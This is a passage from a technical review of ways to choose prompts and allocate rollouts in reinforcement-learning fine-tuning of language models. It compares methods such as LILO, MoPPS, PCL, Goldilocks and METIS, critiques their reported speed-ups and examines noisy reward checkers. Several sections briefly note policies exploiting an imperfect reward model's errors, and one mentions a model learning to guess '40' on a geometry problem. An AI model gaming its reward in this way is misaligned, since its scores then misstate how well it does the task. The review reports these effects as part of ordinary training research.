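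To test this, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the "true" reward and trained five others on its judgements. They also made a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses very similar scores. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
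|---|---|---|
| Five trained reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| Correct rankings, similar scores | 0.11 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |

The sixth reward model, which was perfectly accurate, raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the imperfect models' gains levelled off sooner, and the true reward could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

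After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures are rough because they come from only six reward models. In separate tests with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. Choosing prompts by the variance of a reward model's scores therefore helps the policy learn that model's preferences faster, including its mistakes.

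A developer can also modify prompts whose responses are too similar. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) do this for instruction-following tasks, where a language model marks each response against a list of criteria. At the start of each epoch, a larger model compares two of the policy's responses to each prompt. If it finds them equally good, it adds a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the list. This helps with prompts that have become too easy, but a prompt on which every response fails would need to become easier.

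In one example, the prompt asked for a friendly email reminding an employee that absences of more than two days require a doctor's note. All the responses scored 100. After the larger model added a request for the name of the company policy, the average on the original criteria fell to 92.5 and the standard deviation rose from 0 to 14.9. However, one response that still scored 100 contained the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]", because the prompt had never supplied a name. The change made the scores differ, but the higher-scoring email was not obviously more useful.

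Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 4,000 prompts for three epochs. The average score over five measures on three benchmarks was 49.1 before training, 50.5 after training on the original prompts and 52.0 after training with the added requirements. They also compared ways of choosing which prompts to change, using a simpler average with one measure per benchmark. On this average, the original prompts scored 42.0 and the full method scored 43.2. Adding requirements to a random 28% of prompts, the same share that the larger model chose on average, scored 42.8 and so gave about two-thirds of the full method's improvement. Adding them to the prompts with the lowest reward variance scored 42.5, slightly worse than choosing at random.

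## Estimating usefulness before paying for it

A developer who wants prompts in a certain range of pass rates first has to find them. Generating and checking rollouts measures the pass rate directly, but generation is already one of the most time-consuming parts of training. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), generation took at least half the training time when Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with GRPO on four A40 GPUs. Faster methods estimate the pass rate from earlier rollouts, the text of the prompt or results on similar prompts.

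### Generating first and discarding later

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling, which generates a group for each prompt, discards the zero-variance groups and continues with new prompts until the batch is full. If a share z of the groups has zero variance, filling the batch takes 1/(1 − z) times as many rollouts as it would if none did, or 2.5 times as many at z = 60%.

LILO, the method of Foster and colleagues, also ranks the mixed groups. Each training step works as follows:

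1. Draw four times as many questions as the batch needs.
2. Generate eight answers to each question and let p̂ be the share that are correct.
3. Train on the quarter of the questions with the highest p̂(1 − p̂).

If training uses eight answers per question, it can reuse the answers from the second step, and each training step generates four times as many rollouts as usual. If training uses hundreds of answers per question, the extra eight add little to the total.

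| Training run | Final test accuracy without LILO | Final test accuracy with LILO | Reduction in steps to reach the baseline's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5-fold |
| PPO on GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9-fold |
| VinePPO on MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2-fold |
| VinePPO on GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3-fold |
| GRPO on ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5-fold |

The last column counts only steps, and LILO's steps take longer. A PPO step took 220 seconds, including 20 for generation, while a LILO step took 280, including 80 for generation. If PPO needs 1,000 steps to reach its best accuracy on MATH, LILO needs 400, which roughly halves training time, from 61 hours to 31. The number of rollouts rises by a factor of 1.6, from 512,000 to about 819,000.

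VinePPO already generates many extra answers to estimate the value of intermediate reasoning steps, so adding LILO lengthened each training step only from 2,000 to 2,050 seconds. On MATH, LILO needed 3.2 times fewer training steps, which reduced training time by a factor of about 3.1.

The time saved depends on how much of each step is spent on generation. If generation takes a share s of the step time, quadrupling generation makes each step 1 + 3s times as long. At s = 50%, each step takes 2.5 times as long, which would cancel the saving from PPO on MATH. At s = 17%, each step takes about 1.5 times as long, which would cancel the 1.5-fold reduction in steps from the GRPO run.

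Foster and colleagues reply that generation is easier to speed up than training, because separate machines can generate answers without exchanging gradients. They add that many LILO runs levelled off at a higher accuracy than the baseline, so giving the baseline more time would not have closed the gap. When they trained PPO on all the extra answers instead of discarding three-quarters of them, it could come close to LILO's accuracy but took much longer.

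Useful questions also become rarer as the policy improves. When VinePPO's training accuracy on GSM8K approached 95%, LILO could not fill its batches with high-variance questions until Foster and colleagues doubled the candidate pool.

One experiment tested whether searching for high-variance questions less often could save rollouts. Half of each batch came from a store of these questions, and the other half was random. Refreshing the store every 50, 10 or even 5 steps caused the policy to overfit to the stored questions. This was prevented only by refreshing the store at every step.

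Another version uses no more rollouts than ordinary training. It generates two answers to every candidate question, then repeatedly picks a question with probability proportional to its estimated variance and generates two more answers to it. The resulting batches had nearly as much variance as LILO's. However, a question whose first two answers are both right or both wrong has an estimated variance of zero, so it gets no more answers. This happens to half the questions with a 50% pass rate and 82% of those with a 10% pass rate.

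### A running estimate for each prompt

Training already produces rollouts, so a developer can record their results and use them the next time a prompt is a candidate. MoPPS, the method in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, uses these results to maintain a probability distribution over each prompt's pass rate. BOTS is also Bayesian and accumulates evidence about each task.

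The usual choice is a Beta distribution, because updating it requires only addition. It has two parameters, a and b, and Beta(1, 1) treats every pass rate as equally likely. Each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b. The expected reward variance is then

$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] = \frac{ab}{(a+b)(a+b+1)}$$

After two successes in eight rollouts, for example, Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(3, 7), and the expected variance is 21/110 ≈ 0.19.

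| Results so far | Distribution | Average pass rate | Expected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0 of 8 correct | Beta(1, 9) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 2 of 8 correct | Beta(3, 7) | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 4 of 8 correct | Beta(5, 5) | 0.50 | 0.23 |

A prompt that failed all eight attempts still has some expected variance, whereas p̂(1 − p̂) would be zero. The first and third rows also show that the average pass rate can be misleading. The untested prompt has an average of 0.5 only because nobody has tried it. A rule that favors averages near 0.5 would choose it over the prompt with two successes, even though the untested prompt has the lower expected variance.

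MoPPS chooses prompts by Thompson sampling, the bandit strategy described in the background section. It draws one plausible pass rate from each prompt's distribution and picks the prompts whose draws are closest to a target. Draws for prompts with few results vary widely, so MoPPS picks some of these prompts even if their averages are far from the target. This takes a few additions and random draws per prompt, with no extra rollouts.

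The main weakness is that old results describe an older policy. Suppose a prompt has 20 successes in 80 rollouts, and its true pass rate has since risen to 75%. Six successes in the next eight rollouts move the estimate only from 26% to 30%. The usual remedy is to shrink the old counts before adding new ones. If the developer divides both parameters by ten, the same eight results move the estimate to 50%. Shrinking the counts makes the estimate adapt faster but also makes it noisier.

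A running estimate is also useless for prompts that the policy has never tried. OpenMathReasoning contains over three million problems. In one of the GRPO runs by Mahrooghi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B trained for 17,000 steps with 16 problems each, so it tried at most 9% of the dataset.

### Predicting from the text of the prompt

*Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate value model to predict the pass rate from the prompt alone. The method, PCL, scores a pool of random prompts, trains the policy on those with predicted pass rates closest to 0.5, and then trains the value model on the observed pass rates. Scoring a prompt requires running the value model once instead of generating a full set of answers.

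Paper Notes' summary of the method, *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, lists typical settings of 512 prompts per step, chosen from a pool four times as large, with 16 rollouts for each chosen prompt. It reports that the value model's predictions are about as accurate as estimates from three rollouts.

A prompt with a predicted pass rate of 0.5 can still produce groups with zero reward variance. Suppose the predictor cannot distinguish prompts the policy always solves from prompts it never solves, and both are equally common. Predicting 0.5 for all of them minimizes the average squared error. PCL would then give these prompts its best possible score, although every group they produced would have zero variance.

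Mahrooghi and colleagues work out the general relationship. Let μ be the average pass rate of the prompts that the predictor cannot tell apart. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where Var(p) is the variance of the pass rate across those prompts. If half have a pass rate of 10% and half 90%, μ is 0.5 but the expected variance is only 0.09. A set in which every prompt has a pass rate of 25% has an expected variance of 0.19, yet PCL would rank it lower. The same formula explains the untested prompt in the Beta example, where the uncertainty concerns a single prompt.

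Their own method, Goldilocks, therefore predicts the standard deviation of the rewards directly. To choose each prompt, it does the following:

1. Draw eight random candidates.
2. Have a selector, a network with 0.6 billion parameters, predict the standard deviation for each one from its text.
3. With 80% probability take the candidate with the highest prediction, and otherwise take a random one.
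4. Generate 16 rollouts, train the policy with GRPO and store the observed standard deviation.

The selector trains regularly on the latest 128 results. The random choices give it a chance to discover prompts that it has underestimated.

In this setup, any mixed group has a standard deviation between 0.24 and 0.5. An accurate predicted standard deviation of 0.4 therefore guarantees that at least 80% of groups with that prediction will be mixed, but a predicted pass rate of 0.5 gives no such guarantee.

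Mahrooghi and colleagues compared Goldilocks with plain GRPO and PCL on OpenMathReasoning. On Polaris, which has only about 50,000 questions, they also compared it with MoPPS. Each method had eight GPUs, but Goldilocks and PCL used one for the prediction network, so their training batches were one-eighth smaller. The last column shows how many fewer steps Goldilocks needed to reach GRPO's final accuracy.

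| Training set and policy | GRPO | PCL | MoPPS | Goldilocks | Steps saved by Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathReasoning, OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 14.5% | – | **20.0%** | 64.0% |
| OpenMathReasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 37.5% | – | **44.6%** | 28.4% |
| OpenMathReasoning, Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 53.9% | – | **56.7%** | 41.9% |
| OpenMathReasoning, Phi-4-mini | 40.1% | 38.4% | – | **44.3%** | 48.8% |
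| OpenMathReasoning, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 50.6% | – | **52.6%** | 49.4% |
| Polaris, OLMo2-1B | 21.2% | 18.7% | 20.0% | **23.1%** | 51.7% |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.5% | 19.9% | 21.6% | **22.3%** | 40.0% |
| Polaris, Qwen3-4B | 31.3% | 30.1% | 31.0% | **31.6%** | 26.0% |
| Polaris, Phi-4-mini | 21.4% | 23.4% | 22.7% | **25.9%** | 78.0% |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-7B | 33.6% | 33.9% | **38.9%** | 36.0% | 42.5% |

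Goldilocks's improvement over GRPO on OpenMathReasoning is well supported. Across four seeds, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 44.5% with Goldilocks (standard deviation 0.3 points) and 40.3% without it (0.6 points). Two of the differences on Polaris are about one point or less and could easily be chance.

MoPPS won one of its five comparisons, by about three points, and needed 58.6% fewer steps than GRPO in that run. Mahrooghi and colleagues expected Polaris to suit MoPPS because the policy trains on each question repeatedly, but the number of repetitions doesn't explain this result. Going by the batch sizes and step counts, Qwen2.5-7B trained on each question about six times on average. OLMo2-1B trained on each about 37 times, and MoPPS did worse than plain GRPO with that model.

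The comparison with PCL fits the argument about variance. In training Qwen2.5-7B, PCL kept the average reward closer to 0.5, but Goldilocks produced far fewer zero-variance groups. An average of 0.5 can come from a mix of very easy and very hard prompts.

Still, the two methods differ in more than their targets. Goldilocks reuses its latest 128 results, and its selector has a learning rate ten times as high. PCL also ran with 14 to 56 prompts per step instead of the 512 described in Paper Notes, so its value model had fewer new results to learn from at each step. Changing only the target would show how much it matters.

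Choosing from a larger pool of candidates didn't improve Goldilocks' accuracy. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, pools of 8, 16 and 32 candidates gave final accuracies of 44.6%, 43.8% and 44.0%. Raising the share of random exploration from 20% to 50% lowered the accuracy to 42.4%, while removing random exploration entirely lowered it only to 44.3%.

### Asking the policy itself

*Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes METIS, a method in which the policy itself estimates a prompt's reward variance, without a second network. The policy reads the candidate prompt together with three prompts from the previous step and their measured reward variances, one low, one medium and one high. It then writes an estimate between 0 and 0.25 for the candidate, and training uses the candidates with the highest estimates.

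After generating the rollouts, METIS also rewards the policy for the accuracy of its estimate:

$$R = 1 - \big(4(\hat v - v)\big)^2$$

Here v̂ is the estimate and v is the measured variance. For the divisor problem, with three correct answers out of eight, v is 0.234. An estimate of 0.15 would earn a reward of 0.89. The policy trains on this reward, with a weight of 0.01, alongside the reward for solving problems.

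Only the chosen prompts get rollouts, so METIS corrects overestimates directly but never checks a prompt that the policy has rated too low. Even so, it trained on 82% to 91% of the available prompts over a run, compared with 39% to 46% for PCL. Its short estimates added about 3.9% to the time per step.

The examples cut the share of responses with no usable estimate from 87.6% to 0.3%. Without them, the policy usually tried to solve the problem instead of estimating its variance.

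Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the policy needs to make the estimates itself. With Qwen3-4B, METIS averaged 28.8% on four maths benchmarks. The average was 27.3% when a separate copy of the initial model made the estimates and was trained on their accuracy. It was 28.4% when the policy made the estimates without the estimation reward, and this difference from METIS is within the variation between seeds.

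The overall gains are also modest. For the same model, PCL scored 28.2% and uniform sampling 27.6%, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.0 points over three seeds. But PCL did worse than plain GRPO in seven of the ten comparisons by Mahrooghi and colleagues, so its benefit probably depends on the training setup.

### Bandits over groups of prompts

If there are too many prompts to track separately, a developer can track categories, such as algebra and geometry, or levels of difficulty. Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC), a 2025 method, treats each category as an arm in a multi-armed bandit problem. It estimates each category's usefulness from the absolute size of its prompts' advantages, and draws prompts more often from the categories with the highest estimates. After each new measurement, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the measured value. For example, if it moves one-fifth of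 the way, an estimate of 0.6 and a measurement of 0.9 give a new estimate of 0.66.

For rewards of 0 and 1 under GRPO, SEC's measurement for a group is twice the standard deviation of its rewards, and Goldilocks predicts that standard deviation. A category containing only always-solved and never-solved prompts would therefore have a value of zero, so SEC avoids the problem with averages. Its calculations take almost no compute, and with only a few categories, each gets new results often enough to keep its estimate current.

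SEC cannot choose between problems in the same category. If 20% of the geometry problems are useful, 80% of the rollouts it uses on geometry are wasted. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, SEC had the lowest overhead but was usually less accurate than METIS. With Qwen3-4B on maths, it scored 26.4%, below uniform sampling.

Evidence about one prompt's usefulness can also inform estimates for other prompts when they aren't sorted into fixed categories. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) defines its Bayesian curriculum over the latent geometry of language models, where prompts with similar internal representations lie close together.

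*Actor-Curator* (2026) rewards its bandit for policy improvement instead of variance, and reports higher peak accuracy within 100 steps than PCL and SEC for Qwen2.5-3B. In principle, measuring improvement also favors prompts that help with other prompts, an effect that the variance, p(1 − p), doesn't capture. But improvement after a single step is small and hard to separate from noise.

### How many rollouts each prompt should get

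Once the developer has chosen the prompts, the rollouts still have to be divided among them. If the aim is to reduce the random scatter in the update, the best division follows from a standard result in statistics. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CurES*, derive it for a batch with N rollouts in total:

$$n_i = N\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Here n_i is the number of rollouts for prompt i, and σ_i measures the scatter of one rollout's contribution. If log-likelihood gradients have similar lengths and scatter dominates, σ_i is roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Using the formula to split 72 rollouts between a prompt with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.02 gives about 56 to the first and 16 to the second.

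The preference can reverse if the developer instead wants both groups to be mixed. With 16 rollouts, the hard prompt has only a 28% chance of producing a success. Giving it 64 raises the chance to 73%, and the remaining eight still give the easier prompt a 99% chance of producing a mixed group. Knapsack RL (2025) allocates rollouts with exploration in mind and is named after the problem of packing the most valuable items into a limited space. Each prompt is an item that takes up some of the rollout budget, and its value depends on what the policy could learn from it.

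CurES uses the variance-based division and samples prompts of medium difficulty more often. It splits the dataset into 15 parts and trains for ten steps on each. Before training on each part, it generates four rollouts per prompt to estimate pass rates, then refines the estimates with Beta updates during training. Restarting the estimates for each part limits the influence of old results.

After the same number of training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 44.9% on eight maths benchmarks with CurES and GRPO, and 41.6% with GRPO alone. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the scores were 52.4% and 47.6%. CurES changes both how often it draws each prompt and how many rollouts it gives that prompt, so these results don't isolate the effect of how it divides rollouts.

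Four rollouts also give only a rough estimate. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* allocates rollouts over several rounds, shifting the remaining ones towards high-variance prompts as results come in. In its measurements, generation time was roughly proportional to the number of rollouts once batches were large enough, so splitting generation into rounds need not take longer.

A developer can also ask whether a fixed budget should go to many prompts with few rollouts each or to few prompts with many. Suppose every prompt gets n rollouts. Let B be the variance of the average update between prompts and W the average scatter of one rollout's update within a prompt. If something other than the group supplies the baseline, and supplies it accurately, the variance of the batch's update is

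$$\frac{nB + W}{N}$$

This is smallest at n = 1. More rollouts for the same prompt reduce the scatter, but rollouts for new prompts do too, and they also make the batch more representative.

GRPO cannot use one rollout per prompt, because the advantage would always be zero. With RLOO, which takes the baseline from the other rollouts, W increases by a factor of about n/(n − 1), because the baseline itself is noisy. The variance is then smallest at

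$$n = 1 + \sqrt{W/B}$$

If W is 100 times B, the best group size is 11. Groups of 8 or 16 give almost the same variance, while groups of 2 give 67% more. A perfect separate baseline with one rollout per prompt would give 17% less variance than groups of 11.

A running estimate or a value model could provide such a baseline. *PSPO* (Zhu and He, 2026) keeps a moving average of each prompt's rewards and uses it to calculate more stable advantages. But an inaccurate baseline adds noise. If the baseline is off by 0.1, the average squared advantage increases by 0.01, which is a 4% increase for a prompt the model solves 50% of the time but a 51% increase for one it solves 2% of the time.

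The experiments are less clear than the formula. When Mahrooghi and colleagues kept the number of rollouts per step fixed, plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 40.9% with groups of 8, 41.0% with 16 and 38.4% with 32. These results are consistent with a preference for moderate groups, but they come from only one model. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that changing either the number of prompts or the group size can leave learning per rollout about the same if the developer retunes the training settings. It also describes BroRL, which raises the group size from 16 to 512 and benefits from fewer zero-variance groups and broader exploration.

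### What the headline speed-ups count

The best-known figures for these methods are in different units, so a larger number doesn't mean a faster method.

| Method | Headline figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LILO | 3-fold | Training steps | Up to four times as many rollouts per step |
| CurES | 5.5-fold | Training steps to GRPO's best accuracy on MATH500 | Rollouts for the initial estimates |
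| Goldilocks | 78% fewer | Training steps to GRPO's final accuracy | The work of the selector |
| PCL | 12.1-fold and 16.9-fold | Time to find prompts of medium difficulty | Generating the training rollouts and updating the policy |
| METIS | 2.1-fold | Hours to each run's best checkpoint | Differences in accuracy between those checkpoints |

The number of uncounted rollouts for CurES's initial estimates depends on the size of the dataset. A training step uses 8,192 rollouts, so the ten steps on one part of the dataset use 81,920. If that part contained about 20,000 prompts, the initial estimates would take as many rollouts as the training itself. The 5.5-fold reduction is also specific to GRPO. With REINFORCE++, another training algorithm, it was 1.75-fold.

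Goldilocks reduces rollouts slightly more than it reduces steps. The 78% reduction in steps comes from Phi-4-mini on Polaris, where Goldilocks needed 22% as many steps as GRPO and seven-eighths as many rollouts per step, or 19% as many rollouts in total. The time saved should be close to 78% as long as the selector keeps up, because Goldilocks's batch is smaller in proportion to its number of GPUs. Mahrooghi and colleagues measured elapsed time for Qwen2.5-7B on OpenMathReasoning, where Goldilocks also reached GRPO's accuracy sooner.

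PCL's figures for MATH and DeepScaleR cover only the search for prompts. In the PPO timings for LILO, searching by rollouts adds 60 seconds to a 220-second step. Making that search 12.1 times as fast would cut it to 5 seconds and the whole step from 280 seconds to 225, a saving of 20%. Paper Notes gives more useful figures for complete training runs. On MATH, Qwen3-4B reached almost the same best accuracy with both methods, after 14.0 hours with PCL and 29.2 hours with GRPO. On DeepScaleR, Qwen3-8B took 41.8 hours with PCL and 69.5 with dynamic sampling.

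METIS measures speed-up in hours, but it compares how long two runs took to reach their own best results, so a method that stops improving early can look fast. With Qwen3-4B on maths, for example, SEC gets a 1.4-fold speed-up because it peaked after 8.4 hours, compared with 11.9 for uniform sampling, but its accuracy was 1.2 points lower.

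## When a high score does not mean a useful example

Selecting prompts by reward variance would sometimes pick the wrong ones even if the variance were estimated perfectly. Variance only limits how large an update can be. When variance is high, the reward may still be wrong, the update may rest on a single response, or it may move the policy in a direction that doesn't help.

### Noise in the reward

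Real checkers make fewer mistakes than the coin-flipping one described earlier, but they distort the ranking of prompts in a similar way. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, describe a checker by its false-positive rate ρ⁺ (how often it accepts a wrong response) and its false-negative rate ρ⁻ (how often it rejects a correct one). The observed pass rate p̃ and its gradient are then

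$$\tilde p = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,p, \qquad \nabla_\theta\,\tilde p = (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

For the coin-flipping checker, both rates are 0.5, so the gradient is zero even though the variance is at its maximum. With ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.3, every prompt keeps half its gradient, but the variances change very unevenly:

| True pass rate | Observed pass rate | True variance | Observed variance | Groups of eight that look mixed |
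|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 2% | 21% | 0.02 | 0.17 | 85% |
| 0% | 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 83% |

The policy never solves the last prompt, yet a filter that selects mixed groups would accept it five times out of six. A prompt with this problem keeps producing mixed groups while its pass rate does not change.

If the checker's mistakes are random, judging the same rollouts twice reveals them. The covariance between the two judgements is (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)² p(1 − p), which is 0.0625, 0.0049 and 0 for the three prompts, so ranking the prompts by covariance restores their true order without new rollouts. This doesn't work for a parser that always rejects "1/2" when the key has "0.5", because it makes the same mistake both times.

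El Mansouri and colleagues correct the update instead of the selection. They replace each observed reward r̃ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

whose average equals the true reward. To estimate the two rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and alter half of the correct answers. On GSM8K, one reward model accepted 2% of the altered answers and rejected 39% of the correct ones. With that reward model, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%.

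However, they used the same two rates for every prompt. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the correction then multiplies every advantage by the same constant, here 1.7, because subtracting the group average cancels the ρ⁺ in the numerator. This is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for leaving the reference model, and it treats noisy and clean prompts alike. When El Mansouri and colleagues simulated error rates of 10% and 20%, the corrected Llama run reached 71.0%, above the 65.7% it reached with perfect rewards. They suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, but a learning rate that was originally too low or a penalty that was too strong could also explain the result. Applying the same multiplier to perfect rewards would test this.

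GRPO's division cancels the constant. Dividing by an estimate of the true standard deviation instead avoids this, and it raised Qwen3-0.6B from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with another. It also changes how much weight each prompt gets, though not always for the better. When the policy never solves a prompt, the estimated true variance is close to zero, and dividing by its square root magnifies an update that comes entirely from false positives.

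Noise can also come from the responses themselves when training compares something else. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, train a model to write system prompts, the general instructions that a second, frozen model reads before each question. The reward for a system prompt is the frozen model's accuracy. In ordinary GRPO, differences between responses are what the policy learns from. Here the policy learns from differences between system prompts, and variation among responses to the same system prompt is noise. For one question, N system prompts and M responses to each, the expected variance of the measured rewards is

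$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left[\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\,\frac{p_n(1-p_n)}{M} \;+\; (p_n-\bar p)^2\right]$$

where p_n is the frozen model's true accuracy with system prompt n and p̄ is the average of these accuracies. The first term is sampling noise, and the second is the real difference between system prompts.

Suppose there are 16 system prompts and two responses to each. On question A, every system prompt gives 50% accuracy. On question B, half of them give 80% and half give 100%. The total variance is 0.117 for A and 0.048 for B, so ranking by variance would choose A, although all the system prompts do equally well on it. Subtracting an estimate of the noise leaves 0 for A and 0.01 for B.

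Gao and colleagues select questions by this corrected variance. Training on all 30 questions from the 2024 AIME barely changed accuracy on the 2025 exam, from 47.0% to 47.2%. Training on two selected questions raised it to 54.0%, but that was the best of five subsets they tried with this model, and the worst lowered accuracy to 45.0%. The full set failed partly because a system prompt that helps with one question may hurt with another, so averaging over many questions gives all the system prompts similar scores. The analysis also required many responses, 128 for each combination of 16 system prompts and 30 questions, or 61,440 in total.

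### One success in a group

A hard prompt with an accurate checker can still give an unreliable update. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, calculate the signal-to-noise ratio of a GRPO update from a group with k successes among G rollouts. If v₁ and v₀ are the scatter in the log-likelihood gradient of a single correct and a single incorrect rollout, the squared ratio is

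$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\|g_1-g_0\|^2}{v_1/k + v_0/(G-k)}$$

When only one response in a group succeeds, the policy has a single example of a correct solution to learn from. In a group of eight with equal scatter (v₁ = v₀), the squared ratio with one success is 44% of its value with four. The paper states that the ratio keeps rising with the number of successes, but with equal scatter it peaks when half the group succeeds, and seven successes give the same ratio as one.

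A lone success is still riskier than a lone failure if the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers and never rejects a correct one, about 1% of accepted responses are wrong on a prompt the model answers correctly 50% of the time, compared with two-thirds on a prompt it answers correctly 0.5% of the time. When the only accepted response in a group is wrong, GRPO gives it seven times the weight of each of the others. This is one way that training on a very hard problem, such as the geometry problem on which a model learned to guess "40", can lower accuracy.

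Larger groups help, but at a 2% pass rate, even 200 rollouts yield only four successes on average. A developer can also postpone the prompt until the policy solves it more often, or make successes more likely.

Li and colleagues take the last approach. They start with maths questions that the model answered correctly in four out of four attempts, which would provide little or no signal in ordinary GRPO. The same model, in a second role, rewrites about a tenth of a correct solution to make it misleading. The solver has to continue from the corrupted solution and reach the right answer, and the rewriter receives a reward if the solver fails. At first the solver almost never succeeds, so most groups have zero reward variance.

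To get past this stage, the model is given the original passage next to the corrupted one and writes a correction. It is then trained to produce that correction from the corrupted version alone. On GSM8K problems that it could normally solve, Qwen3-4B recovered from corrupted solutions 14% of the time before training, 41% after self-play alone and 98% after training with its own corrections. With corrections written by GPT-5, the rate was 61%. Li and colleagues say the model's own corrections work better because it already assigns them a fairly high probability, so learning to imitate them takes a smaller change.

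### Updates that point the wrong way

The dot product that determines how training on one prompt affects another also works for a whole target task. Let v be the gradient of the average pass rate on the target task, and g the gradient of one training prompt's pass rate. After a small step of size η along g, the target pass rate changes by approximately

$$\Delta p_{target} \approx \eta\; g\cdot v$$

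For example, take a model with two parameters, a target gradient of v = (0.1, 0.2) and a step size of 0.1:

| Prompt | Pass rate | Gradient g | Length of g | g · v | Change in target pass rate | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.10 | +1.0 point | 0.89 |
| B | 50% | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.5 points | −0.45 |
| C | 6% | (0.05, 0.10) | 0.11 | 0.025 | +0.25 points | 1.00 |

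Reward variance doesn't distinguish A from B, although one helps and the other does harm. In a real run, the symptom is that training reward rises while accuracy on the target task stalls or falls.

Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) apply this test to prompt selection in *GradAlign*. In each round, they estimate the target gradient from a small set of trusted validation problems, generate 16 rollouts for each of 5,120 candidate prompts, and train on the quarter whose gradients have the highest cosine similarity to the target. They report better results than accuracy-based filters when rewards were unreliable, when the mix of training problems differed from the target task, and when many training problems were of little use. The method accounts for noise as well as direction, because the gradient from a prompt with purely random rewards averages to zero and so cannot consistently align with the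 target.

The cosine ignores the length of the gradient, so it ranks C above A, although A helps four times as much. Yang and colleagues reply that training usually normalises gradients, but optimisers rescale the combined gradient of a batch, and longer gradients still count for more within that batch. Because of sampling error, the measured cosine does depend partly on length. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that ‖g₁ − g₀‖² is 4 and the average squared length of one rollout's log-likelihood gradient is 100. With 16 rollouts, a perfectly aligned prompt would have a measured cosine of about 0.37 at a 50% pass rate and 0.23 at 10%.

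Yang and colleagues report that scoring the candidates adds about 65% to the training compute, although the settings they list give 52%. The overhead is this low because they train with 128 rollouts per selected problem. With 16, scoring would take four times as much compute as training.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, score prompts using stored responses instead of new rollouts. They collect several responses to every prompt from the initial model and use them to estimate the current policy's gradients. In one of their setups, generating a batch of rollouts took 320 seconds and computing gradients took 36, so reusing stored responses saves most of the scoring time. At the start of each training stage, they rescore all the prompts and train on the best-aligned 10%.

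After 1,000 steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3% on the two target benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, against 69.4% with the full dataset, 69.3% with selection by pass rate and 69.1% with selection by learnability. The headline speed-up of 2.66 times is measured in training steps.

If the initial model failed every stored attempt at a problem, the advantages computed from those attempts are all zero, and so is the estimated gradient, even if the policy has improved since. Yang and colleagues generate new rollouts in every round partly because stored ones may not contain behaviour that appears later in training.

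The usefulness of a high score also depends on the target used to compute it. *LearnAlign* (2025) measures alignment with the training set and gives more weight to learnable prompts. This finds representative examples, but it can't correct a training set that differs from the target task. If the target is a validation set, it has to contain problems that the policy sometimes solves, because there is no target gradient if the policy fails all of them.

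### Prompts that selection stops revisiting

The developer learns only about the prompts that are selected, so some selection mistakes become permanent. A prompt with a 20% pass rate fails all eight attempts 17% of the time, so a rule that permanently drops zero-variance prompts would lose about one in six of these useful prompts after a single visit. It would also lose prompts that are too hard now but would become useful later.

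Selection can also exclude whole types of problem. *Manifold Bandits* compared several samplers on a set of about 17,000 maths problems. Dynamic sampling produced the strongest training signal because it discards every zero-variance group, but training with it gave poor results on Chinese maths benchmarks and graduate-level science questions. The paper suggests that this is partly because the original implementation fills each batch in order of arrival and skips surplus prompts, which tends to lose the rarer types of problem.

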